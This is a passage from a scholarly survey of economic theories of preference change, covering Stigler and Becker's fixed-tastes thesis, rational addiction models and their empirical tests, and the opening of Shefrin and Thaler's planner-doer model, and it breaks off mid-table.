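The last restriction is foresight: people consider how today's consumption will affect what they enjoy later. Adding 100 to both of the tea drinker's numbers at forty does not change what she drinks at forty. But if she knows at twenty that what she drinks then determines which history she will have at forty, she has a strong reason to choose the drink that leads to the history with the extra 100. Her early choices therefore reveal how she ranks whole histories, and her later choices have to agree with that ranking.

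Foresight, combined with one fixed function and steady discounting (or none), therefore rules out broken plans. Reversals are evidence against this combination of assumptions, but they don't show which one is false. Jacobs makes the general point that economists can test whether preferences are stable only by assuming they are rational, and vice versa.

Stigler and Becker reply to the charge of emptiness by pointing to what their approach predicts. For example, they expect the spouse whose time is worth less in the market to keep up with the latest books, so a wife should be better read relative to her husband the more he earns and the less she earns. They also expect purchases of heavily advertised goods to vary with a person's age and length of residence in a community, because both affect how much the person knows. Someone who merely says that tastes differ has no reason to expect either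 pattern. These predictions are an advantage, but they come from assumptions about time and information that could also hold for a person whose tastes changed.

### Prices that depend on tastes

Critics have doubted that the price restriction is as strict as it looks. Pollak and Michael Wachter argued in 1975 that household production by itself adds nothing to the ordinary theory of demand. *Allocating Time* gives a short proof. If a household can turn one unit of each good into one unit of a matching commodity without spending any time, a utility function over commodities is just a utility function over goods, so any behaviour that the ordinary theory allows is possible here too. To rule out more behaviour, an economist must make further assumptions, for instance about how households turn goods and time into commodities.

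Pollak and Wachter also showed that shadow prices are independent of tastes only under special conditions. There must be no joint production, which occurs when, for example, a man enjoys the cooking as well as the dinner. There must also be constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the output. Suppose two neighbours have identical plots and equal skill, and growing Z crates of vegetables takes Z² hours. At that output, growing slightly more takes 2Z hours per crate. Because of taste alone, the neighbour who likes vegetables less grows two crates and faces a shadow price of four hours per crate, while the other grows three and faces a price of six.

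The music model has this problem even with constant returns and no joint production. In the earlier example, a unit of appreciation cost £12 of a listener's time but saved her £1 in each of five later years, so its shadow price was £7. The saving depends on how much she will listen in those years. A keener listener with the same wage and skill, who plans to listen twice as much, would save £2 a year and face a shadow price of £2. Stigler and Becker can avoid this by assuming that everyone is equally keen, but then the price restriction depends on the similarity restriction, which is the hardest to test.

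The economist Tyler Cowen made a broader objection in 1989. As Jacobs quotes him, Cowen saw no radical difference between assuming that listening changes how well music produces relaxation and assuming that it changes the taste for music, and he thought either assumption could be arbitrary. Joel Sobel later complained that the amount of human capital, the production functions and the commodities themselves "can be freely selected by the modeler". Jacobs concludes that the pure Stigler-Becker approach is practically irrefutable and therefore no better than saying that tastes change arbitrarily.

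Cowen's objection holds for an economist who sees only hours and prices, as the example with S and a shows. It is weaker when somebody can measure the capital. Drug tolerance leaves traces in the body, and a music teacher can tell whether a pupil hears more than she did last year. Jacobs's verdict therefore seems too harsh for those cases, but fair for commodities such as prestige and euphoria.

The philosopher Richard Bradley (2009) examines a more general version of the claim in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. He takes Becker's thesis to be that people maximise expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes, and that this provides a general framework for explaining behaviour. He compares three models of how a person's preferences could change. In the most restrictive model, only her information changes. A less restrictive model also lets her change the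 prior beliefs she uses to interpret new information, but keeps her fundamental desires fixed. In the most general model, her fundamental desires can change too.

New information can change what a person prefers without changing her tastes. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer the left one as soon as she learns that it has won. But a person can't expect new information to raise or lower her estimate on average, because she would already have adjusted it. Suppose a student expects to get 5 units of enjoyment from a career in law, and a year of classes might raise that estimate to 7 or lower it to 3, with equal chances. If she were certain that the classes would raise it to 7, and trusted the result, she would already expect 7. So when people can predict which way their preferences will move, as a teenager might predict that she will care more about gardens at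 fifty, new information is a poor explanation. Something else must change, such as their skills, circumstances or desires.

Bradley also objects that the changes in belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. This objection doesn't apply directly to consumption capital, which is mostly skill or bodily condition rather than belief, but it does apply to Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising, which explains advertising's effect on demand entirely through the household's beliefs about the product, right or wrong.

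Defenders of fixed tastes can also argue that people discover their tastes. The economist James Mirrlees remarked that a traveller does not know what visiting the Taj Mahal will be like, but is much less uncertain about her tastes once she gets there. Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people's choices become stable and consistent if they have enough incentive, feedback and practice. The experimental evidence is mixed. Jacobs points out that nobody can refute Plott's hypothesis until its supporters specify how much practice is enough.

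### Models in which tastes change

Economists have built many models of preference change, although Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change*, calls the subject a "blind spot" for economics. Jacobs notes that these models have not reached the standard textbooks.

Pollak's 1970 model of habit formation is one of the oldest. In one version, a person's utility depends on how far her consumption x exceeds a habit stock h that her past consumption has built up. The more she consumed before, the more she needs now to be equally satisfied. Pollak assumed that she doesn't consider how today's purchases will affect her later needs.

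If she does consider it, the model turns into one with fixed tastes. Suppose she has three years left, there is no interest, a unit of consumption costs £1, and her habit each year is half of what she consumed the year before. Let z be the amount by which her consumption exceeds her habit. An extra unit of z in year 1 costs £1 that year. It also raises her habit by half a unit in year 2 and a quarter in year 3, so keeping z at the planned level in those years costs another 50p and 25p. The full price of z is therefore £1.75 in year 1, £1.50 in year 2 and £1 in year 3. If she consumed 8 units the year before, keeping up that old habit will cost her £4, £2 and £1, which is like being £7 poorer at the start. With these prices and this wealth, she behaves exactly like someone with a fixed taste for z. Jacobs credits the general result to a 1981 paper by Frans Spinnewyn, which showed that the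 Stigler-Becker approach is equivalent to a model of rational habit formation.

Pollak's original consumer behaves differently, because she acts as if z cost £1 every year. The two models therefore differ observably in foresight, not in whether tastes are fixed. The evidence on foresight is mixed. According to Jacobs, Panos Pashardes found signs of it in British consumption data, while John Muellbauer found signs of short-sightedness in American data. The evidence for habits is stronger. In an early study of American demand, Hendrik Houthakker and Lester Taylor found habits for most of the commodities they examined. Later studies of individual households found them in several countries, though some found none. Consumption capital can explain any of these habits equally well.

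Other models describe people whose reasons change. In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change. Their own model describes each option by its position on many dimensions, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. A couple choosing a house might care about its price and its distance from work. After they have a child, the distance to the nearest school starts to matter too, and they prefer a different house, even though they may have known that distance all along.

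An economist could put the couple's motivating dimensions into h and call the resulting function fixed. Dietrich and List later objected that treating every such change as new information would require people to hold beliefs and preferences about vastly more possibilities, which seems psychologically unrealistic. This is a good argument against treating the enlarged function as a description of how people think, but it is weaker against economists who, like Stigler and Becker, judge an assumption by its results.

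People may also have some control over what they come to value. In a model by Yew-Kwang Ng and Jianguo Wang that Jacobs describes, a person gets utility V(x, a) − K(Δa), where a might be how materialistic he is and K is the utility he loses by changing it. If becoming less materialistic would raise V from 6 to 9, he makes the change when K is 2 but not when K is 4. His attitude to possessions can change, but the utility function stays the same, so this too is a fixed-taste model.

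Bernheim and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, describe a kind of preference change that is harder to explain with fixed tastes. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When someone evaluates a possible future, she gives some weight to the worldview she holds now and some to the one she would hold then. A trait called mindset flexibility determines these weights.

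Suppose a banker with a commercial worldview rates banking at 8 and teaching at 3, while a teacher with a worldview centred on service rates teaching at 9 and banking at 2. Each considers switching to the other's job and worldview together. If both give equal weight to their present and future worldviews, the banker values the switch at 6, the average of 3 and 9, and stays a banker. The teacher values the opposite switch at 5, the average of 2 and 8, and stays a teacher. They are comparing the same two packages of job and worldview, but they rank them in opposite orders. If the banker somehow came to hold the teacher's worldview, her ranking of the packages would reverse. No single function of job and worldview fits both rankings. (If all the weight fell on the future worldview, both people would prefer teaching, and one function would be enough.)

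Tastes really change, in what seems the most useful sense, when a person ranks the same complete futures, including histories and skills, differently at two dates although she has learned nothing relevant in between. Someone could still call her tastes fixed by treating the worldview from which she judges as another entry in h. But the function would then have nothing in common before and after the change, and we would learn nothing about her by calling it fixed. An economist could look for such a change by asking people about whole futures instead of single purchases, though their answers would be hypothetical.

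Philosophers often want to know what happens in a person's mind, not just what she chooses. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. They call a preference fundamental if it does not rest on another preference combined with a belief. For example, wanting the left-hand lottery ticket rests on wanting to win, but liking the smell of old books may be fundamental. They argue that a chain of preferences, each resting on the next, must end somewhere, because a brain can store only finitely many and it would be odd for two preferences to justify each other.

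On this definition, information can change a taste without justifying the change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses her desire for company after learning from a letter that someone she loves has died. Her taste changed, although she hadn't learned that parties were less fun than she had thought.

They also argue from biology that heroin interferes with the nervous system, and that if preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if heavy use left every fundamental preference untouched. They think growing up and pregnancy may change preferences in the same way. The argument makes real changes in taste plausible, but a change in the brain isn't automatically a change in preference. If the same dose produces less euphoria, Stigler and Becker can count that as lost capital rather than a change in taste, but if a user wants euphoria more than before,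 relative to everything else, a mentalist has good reason to say that his taste has changed. Brain research and people's own reports could help distinguish these cases, but only for someone who accepts that a preference is more than a pattern of choices.

### Migrants and their shopping

People who move are useful for studying tastes because they face the same shops and prices as their new neighbours but have lived elsewhere. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, combined purchase records from about 38,000 American households with a survey of where their members had lived. The leading brand of a packaged good often differs from one state to another, so the researchers could compare what migrants bought with what people bought in their old and new states.

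About 60 per cent of the gap between the two states closed as soon as people moved. The rest closed slowly, and half of it remained after twenty years. Suppose a brand has 70 per cent of sales in a migrant's old state and 50 per cent in her new one. On average, the brand's share of such migrants' purchases would fall to about 58 per cent on arrival and about 54 per cent two decades later. The researchers estimated that brand preferences formed by past experience explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in market shares.

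This is strong evidence against a fixed ranking of brands that is the same for everyone and independent of history, but not against consumption capital. The researchers' own model includes a stock of capital that past purchases build up. Stigler and Becker would have difficulty saying what that capital consists of. Appreciating a symphony takes practice, but it is hard to see what skill a person needs to prefer one brand of ketchup to another. Knowledge is a better candidate, given their prediction about length of residence. Yet a shopper can learn what a rival ketchup tastes like in one meal, so a lack of knowledge should not last for decades unless she never tries it.

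Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, studied people who had moved between Indian states. They got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than their neighbours did, even in households that were eating very little. Migrants kept buying the foods of their home states, including where those foods were expensive. Atkin estimated that the worst-affected households, in which both husband and wife had migrated to a place where local prices did not suit their preferences, would have consumed 7 per cent more calories if they had shared their neighbours' preferences.

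Here consumption capital is a much more natural explanation. A cook who grew up with rice may not know how to make a good meal from wheat, so a wheat dinner has a high shadow price for her even when wheat is cheap. Teaching migrants to cook the local food could test this. If they became as good at it as their neighbours and still paid extra for the food of home, skill would not be the reason. Stigler and Becker could then appeal to a capital of childhood memories, but that would be hard to distinguish from a taste. Neither migrant study measured cooking skill or any other capital separately from what people bought, so neither can show which of the two explanations is right.

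### Measuring the same people twice

A more direct approach is to measure someone's preferences and measure them again later. Researchers usually offer people choices between a safe sum and a gamble, or between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and pay them according to some of their answers.

Andersen, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (*Lost in State Space*, 2008) repeated such a test with Danish adults over 17 months and found no general tendency for people to become more or less averse to risk. Meier and Sprenger (*Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, 2015) offered about 1,400 Americans choices between earlier and later payments in each of two years. Impatience in the group as a whole hardly changed. Individuals' answers in the two years were correlated, but some people changed theirs, and these changes had little connection with changes in their circumstances. Chuang and Schechter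 (*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, 2015) found much less stability in experiments with villagers in Paraguay over several years.

The average can stay stable even if individuals change a lot, since some people may become more patient while others become less so. Unstable individual answers are also weak evidence of changing tastes, because people make mistakes and answer carelessly. To separate real change from error, researchers would need to repeat the test within a few days, when tastes have had little time to change, and see how much more the answers differ after a year.

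Consumption capital does little to explain these results, because enjoying a cash payment requires no skill. Stigler and Becker would have to look to income, borrowing costs or other risks in people's lives. If some people in Meier and Sprenger's study really did become more or less patient, the weak connection between those changes and their circumstances counts against that explanation, although the study could not observe everything that might have changed. The people whose answers stayed the same support the claim that tastes are stable over time, but many of them were persistently more impatient than others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone's tastes are alike.

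## Can addiction be a consistent plan?

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that addictions such as smoking and heavy drinking are usually a form of drift, though they look like clear cases of reversal because many people keep going despite meaning to stop. In their theory, even a strong addict has stable preferences, foresees what each cigarette will do to him, and follows the plan that gives him the most utility over his life. This is the most developed form of the fixed-taste account, and it turns Stigler and Becker's few pages on heroin into a model that economists could test.

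### A stock of past use

At each moment, a person's utility is u(y, c, S), where c is his consumption of the addictive good, y is everything else he consumes, and S is a stock left by his past use of c. He maximises

∫ e^(−σt) · u(y(t), c(t), S(t)) dt,

where σ is the rate at which he discounts the future. The stock follows a simple rule:

rate of change of S = c − dS.

Here d is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. If d is 0.5 a year, a man with a stock S of 10 who consumes 5 units a year keeps his stock at 10. He can borrow and lend, and his earnings may depend on S. Becker and Murphy's example is heavy drinking, which reduces a pilot's productivity more than a janitor's.

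In the 1977 model, past use changed how efficiently a household produced commodities such as music appreciation or euphoria, and the utility function contained only these commodities. Becker and Murphy put the stock of past use directly into the utility function, so their model doesn't require measuring euphoria. The stock always rises with use. An addiction is harmful if a larger stock lowers utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them.

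A utility function that includes a person's history can fit any choices, so the theory's testable predictions come from the rule for S and the assumption that people look ahead.

Becker and Murphy also allow discounting, which Stigler and Becker had said was incompatible with stable preferences. They admit one might hesitate to call a person rational if he ignores the future entirely. For readers who object to any impatience, they suggest another interpretation of σ. For a person who doesn't discount, it is roughly one divided by his remaining years of life, or 2 per cent with fifty years left and 20 per cent with five. Other things equal, old people should therefore become addicted more easily, although people who reach old age are less likely to have strong harmful addictions.

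Stigler and Becker wondered why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Becker and Murphy can answer that people differ in their discount rates, in how fast the effects of past use wear off, and in how strongly past use affects present enjoyment. But answering this way means largely giving up the claim that everyone has similar tastes.

### When past use increases present use

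Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. The technical name for this is adjacent complementarity. It requires past use to raise the marginal utility of present use, so that a cigarette is worth more to someone who has been smoking. That isn't sufficient, because a smoker who looks ahead also knows that another cigarette adds to a stock that is already harming him. In the version with quadratic utility, adjacent complementarity holds when

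(σ + 2d) · u_cS > −u_SS.

The term u_cS is how much one more unit of stock raises the marginal utility of consumption. The term −u_SS measures how quickly further units of stock become more harmful, or less beneficial, including through their effects on earnings.

Suppose u_cS is 2, −u_SS is 1 and σ is 0.1. If d is 0.3, the left side is 1.4 and the good is addictive. If d is 0.1, the left side is 0.6. Past use still raises the marginal utility of present use by the same amount, but it now reduces present use because the harm lasts longer and he takes that into account.

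A higher σ makes the condition easier to meet. It also makes harmful goods more attractive and beneficial goods less so, because their later effects count for less. Becker and Murphy therefore expect drug addicts to be present-oriented and joggers to be future-oriented.

### Tipping points, quitting and binges

Suppose half of a man's stock wears off each year (d = 0.5) and his best plan is to consume c = 0.6S − 1 units a year, where S is his stock. At a stock of 10, he consumes 5 units and 5 wear off, so his stock stays the same. A man who starts with a stock of 12 consumes 6.2 units while only 6 wear off, so his stock grows and he consumes more the next year. A man who starts with a stock of 8 consumes 3.8 units while 4 wear off, so his stock shrinks and he consumes less. After fifteen years, the man who started at 12 is consuming about 10 units a year and the man who started at 8 has stopped,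 although they have the same utility function and face the same prices.

A stock of 10 is an unstable steady state. It would persist if undisturbed, but any small departure from it would grow. If the plan were c = 0.3S + 2, the good would still be addictive, but the steady state would be stable because each extra unit of stock would raise use by only 0.3, while 0.5 of that unit would wear off.

The version of the model with concave utility has tipping points only if the consumer is impatient. Each extra unit of the stock can raise use by at most d + σ/2, so the slope of 0.6 in the example requires a discount rate, σ, of about 20 per cent or more. If σ were zero, as Stigler and Becker thought it should be, this version would have no unstable steady states.

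Becker and Murphy add a curve to the consumption rule so that use eventually levels off at a high but stable amount. People end up either near abstinence or at that amount, with few in between. Becker and Murphy think this pattern fits cigarettes and cocaine. Alcohol use is more evenly spread, presumably because many people don't find alcohol addictive.

A temporary event can also push someone past a tipping point. If a bad year leads the man with a stock of 8 to consume 3 extra units, his stock rises to 10.8, and his use then keeps growing after the trouble is over. Becker and Murphy mention divorce, unemployment and the stress of fighting in Vietnam, although most veterans gave up drugs when they came home. They use such events to answer critics who said the theory portrays addicts as happy. They reply that a man may have become addicted because he was miserable, and that he would be even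 more miserable if somebody stopped him.

Abrupt quitting, or going "cold turkey", occurs when the link between past and present use is so strong that utility is no longer concave. Suppose the rest of a smoker's life is worth 6 to him if he smokes twenty a day, 5 if he stops and 3 if he smokes ten, since ten a day would keep the craving alive without satisfying it. A tax rise then lowers the value of smoking twenty by 2 and the value of smoking ten by 1. Smoking twenty is now worth 4 and smoking ten is worth 2, while stopping is still worth 5, so he goes straight from twenty to none. He accepts a large loss now for a larger gain later. Quitting this way doesn't require the kind of tipping point that depends on impatience.

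Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't to single people who say they want to marry but are unable to. Each will act once the long-term benefits of changing sufficiently exceed the short-term losses. In the meantime, a smoker may try a clinic, chewing gum or jogging, and fail several times before he finds a method that works. Laporte and Ferguson, in *Why Should Rational Smokers Find it Hard to Quit?*, point out that the difficulty of quitting is still awkward for the theory, because a rational smoker would have considered how his smoking would end when he made his plan. They introduce uncertainty about how his stock of addiction will build up.

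Becker and Murphy's model needs two stocks to produce binges. In their example of overeating, "eating capital" increases the desire to eat and wears off quickly, while weight reduces the desire to eat and changes slowly. As someone eats more, her eating capital rises first, so she eats even more. Eventually her weight rises enough that she cuts back. Her eating capital then falls, which keeps her eating little even after she starts to lose weight. Once she is thin enough, the cycle starts again. This is a plausible account of repeated dieting, but it is less convincing for a binge that lasts one evening, since weight hardly changes in that time.

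### From the plan to an equation

The theory predicts that a lasting price rise will reduce use more in the long run than at first, because the stock takes time to run down. That would also happen if addicts ignored the future. If they look ahead, a rise they expect to be temporary should reduce use less, even at first, than one they expect to last. They should also cut down before an expected rise, because smoking today is worth less to someone who will smoke less next year.

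Stigler and Becker associated harmful addiction with demand that hardly responds to price, and concluded that punishing dealers mainly takes money from addicts. Becker and Murphy instead expect long-run demand for addictive goods to respond more to price than demand for other goods does, so severe and lasting penalties should greatly reduce heroin use.

A simplified version of the model shows how economists test this. Suppose the stock lasts only a year, so that S is last year's consumption. A smoker's utility in year t, minus what he pays, is

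a·cₜ − (b/2)·cₜ² + k·cₜ·cₜ₋₁ − (h/2)·cₜ₋₁² − pₜ·cₜ.

Here k is the pull of last year's smoking, h is the growing harm it does, and p is the price. Smoking slightly more this year changes this year's utility by a − b·cₜ + k·cₜ₋₁ − pₜ per unit, and next year's by k·cₜ₊₁ − h·cₜ. On the best plan, the first amount plus δ times the second equals zero, where δ is the steady discount factor. Solving for cₜ gives

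cₜ = θ₀ + θ·cₜ₋₁ + δθ·cₜ₊₁ − φ·pₜ,

where θ = k/(b + δh), φ = 1/(b + δh) and θ₀ = a/(b + δh).

Next year's consumption has a positive coefficient if the smoker looks ahead, and a coefficient of zero if the smoker ignores the future, because δ is then zero. Dividing this coefficient by θ, the coefficient on last year's consumption, gives δ. If θ is 0.4 and δ is 0.9, the coefficient on next year's consumption is 0.36. With these values, an unexpected and lasting price rise has about half its full effect in the first year.

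Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, estimated an equation of this kind from cigarette sales and prices in American states between 1955 and 1985. They couldn't simply use next year's smoking to explain this year's, because this year's smoking also affects next year's, so they used past and future prices to isolate changes in past and future smoking. Higher prices last year or next year went with lower sales this year, as the theory predicts, and the long-run elasticity was almost twice the short-run one. A higher federal tax would therefore raise considerably less extra revenue in the long run than at first. Becker and Murphy cite an early draft of the paper that put the long-run elasticity at about 0.6, meaning that a lasting 10 per cent price rise would eventually reduce smoking by about 6 per cent.

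Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, estimated cigarette demand separately by age and education and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others. Laporte, Karimova and Ferguson, in *Quantile regression analysis of the rational addiction model*, found that foresight mattered most, relative to past use, among light smokers and less among heavier ones. Both results are consistent with some foresight, but the second poses a difficulty for a theory that is supposed to explain strong addictions.

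The implied discount rates are another problem. If the coefficients on past and future smoking were 0.4 and 0.2, the discount factor δ would be 0.5, and smokers would be discounting the future at 100 per cent a year. Laporte, Dass and Ferguson (2017) report in *Is the Rational Addiction model inherently impossible to estimate?* that studies of individuals frequently produce odd rates.

### Addicted to milk

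*An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the standard test for rational addiction to goods that nobody considers addictive. In Canadian national data, milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

If milk consumption drifts from year to year for reasons unrelated to planning, each year's departure from the average might be 0.9 times the previous year's, plus a random shock. The best estimate of this year's departure, using the previous and following years, is then about 0.5 times last year's plus 0.5 times next year's. An economist who read those coefficients as θ and δθ would conclude that milk drinkers were heavily addicted and perfectly patient.

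Using prices to isolate changes in consumption is supposed to prevent this mistake. But in Auld and Grootendorst's simulations, false positives were likely when consumption was highly persistent or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. They concluded that time-series data will often be insufficient to distinguish rational addiction from ordinary persistence.

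Laporte, Dass and Ferguson suspect that the trouble is in the equation. When its coefficients are 0.4 and 0.36, the smoker's best plan satisfies it, but so do paths that move away from that plan, with the gap multiplying by about 2.3 every year. A gap of a thousandth of a pack would grow to about four packs in ten years. No sensible smoker would follow such a path, but the equation allows it, and standard statistical methods can go wrong when a process is explosive.

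In *Resolving the milk addiction paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2021) propose estimating the one consumption path that doesn't explode. On that path, this year's consumption depends on last year's consumption and on past, present and future prices, so the equation doesn't need to include next year's consumption. In their simulations, estimating this equation did not produce false evidence of foresight when consumption was merely persistent, even when they added together the consumption of 100 different people. They then applied the equation to Auld and Grootendorst's Canadian data.

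| Good | Last year's consumption | This year's price | Next year's price (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 (0.120) |

Only cigarettes passed, because next year's price had a statistically clear effect on consumption of cigarettes but not of the other goods. This test improves on one that classifies milk as addictive, but the evidence is weaker than the table may suggest. The estimated effect is larger for milk than for cigarettes, though less precise. The cigarette estimate also relies on annual totals since 1968 from Canada alone. If Canadian governments or tobacco firms raised prices because smoking was already declining, next year's price would be related to this year's smoking even if no smoker looked ahead.

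### Taxes announced in advance

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), had raised that worry about the American studies, along with a simpler one, that smokers might not know next year's price. Legislatures enacted only eight of the 160 state cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. When Gruber and Köszegi repeated the 1994 analysis with a separate time trend for each state, the result reversed, and higher taxes next year were associated with more smoking this year.

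They looked for cases where smokers could know about a price rise in advance. States often enact a tax rise weeks or months before it takes effect, and in 68 cases the gap was at least a month. If smokers look ahead, they should smoke less during the gap, while cigarettes are still cheap.

Sales figures can't show this, because people also stock up before a tax increase. In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6. Gruber and Köszegi therefore used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which cover roughly four million births a year and list each mother's state and how much she smoked.

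Gruber and Köszegi found that mothers smoked less after a tax rise was announced but before it took effect. A rise that would add 10 per cent to the price reduced smoking by about 1.8 per cent in that period. The effect was somewhat smaller but still statistically significant when they allowed for separate state trends. They also found no sizeable price increases by sellers ahead of the tax.

This is much better evidence of foresight than the annual studies provide, because a slow decline in smoking is unlikely to coincide with the few months between a vote and a tax. But it comes from women who have just given birth, who have more reason than most smokers to think about quitting. News of a tax might also make them less willing to admit to smoking. Gruber and Köszegi checked Boston newspapers around two Massachusetts tax rises and found no extra anti-smoking advertising, which makes such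 underreporting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Foresight without consistency

A smoker can look ahead and still break her plans. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model and found that a present-biased smoker, like the consistent smoker in the original model, cuts down when she hears of a future tax. They could not tell the two kinds of smoker apart with their data.

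In the simplified equation, a naive present-biased smoker weights next year by βδ instead of δ, so in her plan the coefficient on the smoking she expects next year is βδ times the coefficient on last year's smoking. If β is 0.6 and δ is 0.95, this ratio is 0.57, and an economist who assumed steady discounting would infer a discount rate of about 75 per cent a year. A high implied discount rate could therefore reflect either strong but consistent impatience or present bias.

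Gruber and Köszegi think other evidence favours present bias. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent of that group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to stop were still smoking five years later, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue. The average smoker tried to quit once every eight and a half months, and 54 per cent of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy can explain failed attempts as experiments that teach people how difficult quitting is, but it is hard to believe that people need so many.

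A consistent smoker might also pay for something that makes abstaining easier, but she has no reason to make smoking less pleasant. In one study that Gruber and Köszegi describe, people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked over a daily limit. Such a penalty makes sense for someone who expects to be tempted to break her plan.

More recently, Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020), in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, show that a more general form of the demand equation lets them test whether smokers are time-consistent or naively present-biased. They estimate it for tobacco with data on Russian individuals. In the published version (2021), they emphasise that this equation looks the same as the general rational addiction equation but has richer testable implications. The test does not cover sophisticated present-biased smokers.

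Some economists think the theory was never a credible description of addicts. In a message published by Gelman (2009), Ole Rogeberg, who wrote *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, complained that the theory implies that people inject heroin at increasing rates because they planned to. Many researchers who use the theory don't seem to expect it to describe addicts realistically. In a survey of people who had published peer-reviewed articles on rational addiction, 73 per cent thought it had extended and enriched consumer theory, 56 per cent thought it offered relevant insights into welfare and public policy, 44 per cent found it useful for predicting total consumption, and 39 per cent thought it could tell people who treat addicts something about how addicts choose. Only 27 per cent thought it provided evidence that addictions are sequences of rational choices that maximise the addict's welfare.

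## How does the planner-doer model explain broken plans?

People pay to get rid of options, although in standard consumer theory no one is worse off for having an option they can always turn down. Becker and Murphy's consistent smoker would not gain from losing such an option either. Shefrin and Thaler begin with Christmas clubs, which paid no interest for many years, while an ordinary savings account would have earned interest and let the saver withdraw the money at any time. People also buy whole life insurance, join payroll savings plans and put coins in piggy banks.

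People join Christmas clubs because they expect to save more than they would on their own. If a club merely spared its members the trouble of deciding how much to put aside, they would expect to save no more, on average, than they would without it. Shefrin and Thaler doubt that anyone has ever joined because he always had too much money left for presents.

Thaler came across the same puzzle at a dinner party. In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, he recalls putting out a large bowl of cashews for some fellow economics students. They quickly ate half of it, so he moved the bowl to the pantry, and everyone thanked him. Then they wondered why they were pleased, since any of them could have stopped eating.

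### A planner for Strotz's doers

Strotz had explained broken plans by a discount function that gives extra weight to the near future. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who own an estate. Each year the oldest living brother decides how to divide that year's income, and then he dies. Each brother cares partly about the others, but nobody is responsible for the family as a whole, so in Shefrin and Thaler's terms the person has doers but no planner.

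Strotz thought precommitments could be good or evil, depending on whether they begin later or now. He would trust a person to decide today how much to save starting in a couple of years, but he worried about decisions that bring satisfaction now at a later cost. Shefrin and Thaler find this distinction sensible but say that nothing in his model supports it. They complete the model by assuming that the person shares Strotz's opinion and regards her own short-run impatience as a bias.

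To explain broken plans, Thaler and Shefrin drew on a 1969 book by Donald McIntosh, who distinguished discontinuity from incoherence of purpose. A person's purposes are discontinuous if her preferences change over time, and incoherent if more than one set of preferences influences her at the same moment. A man who wants fish in the afternoon and meat in the evening may feel no conflict at either time, but a dieter who reaches for a second slice of cake while wishing she wouldn't does.

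McIntosh thought that people are born with drives and only later develop a coherent idea of themselves, which never fully integrates those drives. He called self-control paradoxical unless the psyche contains more than one partly independent "energy system". His conclusion seems hasty, because one self could want both to eat cake and to be thin. But Shefrin and Thaler need only the weaker claim that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences.

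### The model

A person lives for T periods and has a different doer in each. The doer in period t controls consumption cₜ and cares only about its own enjoyment, Zₜ(cₜ), which always rises with consumption but by less and less. The single planner cares about all the doers and ranks whole lives by

V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T).

Together the doers can spend no more than the person's total income Y:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ Y.

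Interest is left out for simplicity, and the person can borrow freely against later income.

The shared budget creates the conflict. If nothing restrained the first doer, it would borrow against all the person's future earnings, spend the money, and leave the other doers with nothing. Shefrin and Thaler make the doers completely selfish to simplify the analysis, but they only need a doer to value current consumption relatively more than the planner does.

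The planner has two ways to restrain a doer. One is a rule that limits what the doer can spend, such as a ban on borrowing. The other is to change what the doer wants by raising a parameter θ (theta), which Shefrin and Thaler suggest thinking of as guilt. A higher θ lowers the doer's marginal utility, so that at some point consuming more brings no further enjoyment and the doer stops. Shefrin and Thaler assume that this always lowers the doer's total utility too, so the planner cannot teach a doer to be just as happy with less.

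Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, explains that he and Thaler worked from general assumptions like these without choosing specific functions. To see how the model works, suppose that income is 100 over two periods, that V is the sum of the two doers' utilities, and that each doer's utility is

Z = √c − θc.

Without guilt or rules, the first doer spends all 100. Z₁ is 10, Z₂ is 0 and V is 10.

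Now suppose the planner can use guilt. The first doer keeps spending until the pleasure of another unit, 1/(2√c), has fallen to θ. Spending then equals 1/(4θ²), and guilt has taken away θc, which is exactly half of the pleasure √c. The second doer needs no restraint, because there is no later period to protect. So the planner chooses c₁ to maximise

½√c₁ + √(100 − c₁).

V is highest at c₁ = 20, which requires a θ of about 0.11. The first doer's utility is then 2.24, the second's is 8.94, and V is 11.18. If the planner instead had a binding rule that involved no loss, it would set θ at zero and divide the money equally, giving each doer a utility of 7.07 and raising V to 14.14.

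| Method of control | Spent in period 1 | Spent in period 2 | Z₁ | Z₂ | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
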